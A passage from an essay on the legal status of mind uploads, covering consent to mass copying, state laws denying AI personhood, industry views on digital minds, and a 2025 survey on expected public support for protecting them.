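Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant mind could agree to be copied into an enormous exploited class. Every copy would have consented, so requiring consent would not prevent this. The law would also need to set minimum conditions that no upload could waive.

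### What the law says now

No law anywhere deals properly with uploads, and some recent laws could work against them. In 2022 Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood.

The main argument for such laws is that people and companies shouldn't be able to blame a machine for harm they caused. That is a good reason not to make a chatbot legally responsible for its owner's decisions, but a poor reason to take away a woman's rights because she moved from a brain to a computer. Because an upload would be a program, a court might well apply these laws to her unless legislators made an exception.

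The wider debate is also mostly about AI. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should build AI for people and avoid making it seem like a person. Anthropic, by contrast, has begun assessing the welfare of its models, according to Caviola and Saad. As of their 2025 survey, they knew of no other leading AI company that had publicly acknowledged that current work might produce digital minds, and of no government with a plan for them.

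The survey's respondents expected that, within a decade of the first digital mind, there would be moderate public support for basic protection from harm but only limited support for full civil rights. They also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish. They were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI. Uploads might get more sympathy, since many would have living relatives who recognised them and cared about them.

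Protection from harm is also the easier place to begin, because legislators could ban torture, secret copying and deletion without consent before deciding who should get an uploaded person's property or how many votes a person and their copies should have.
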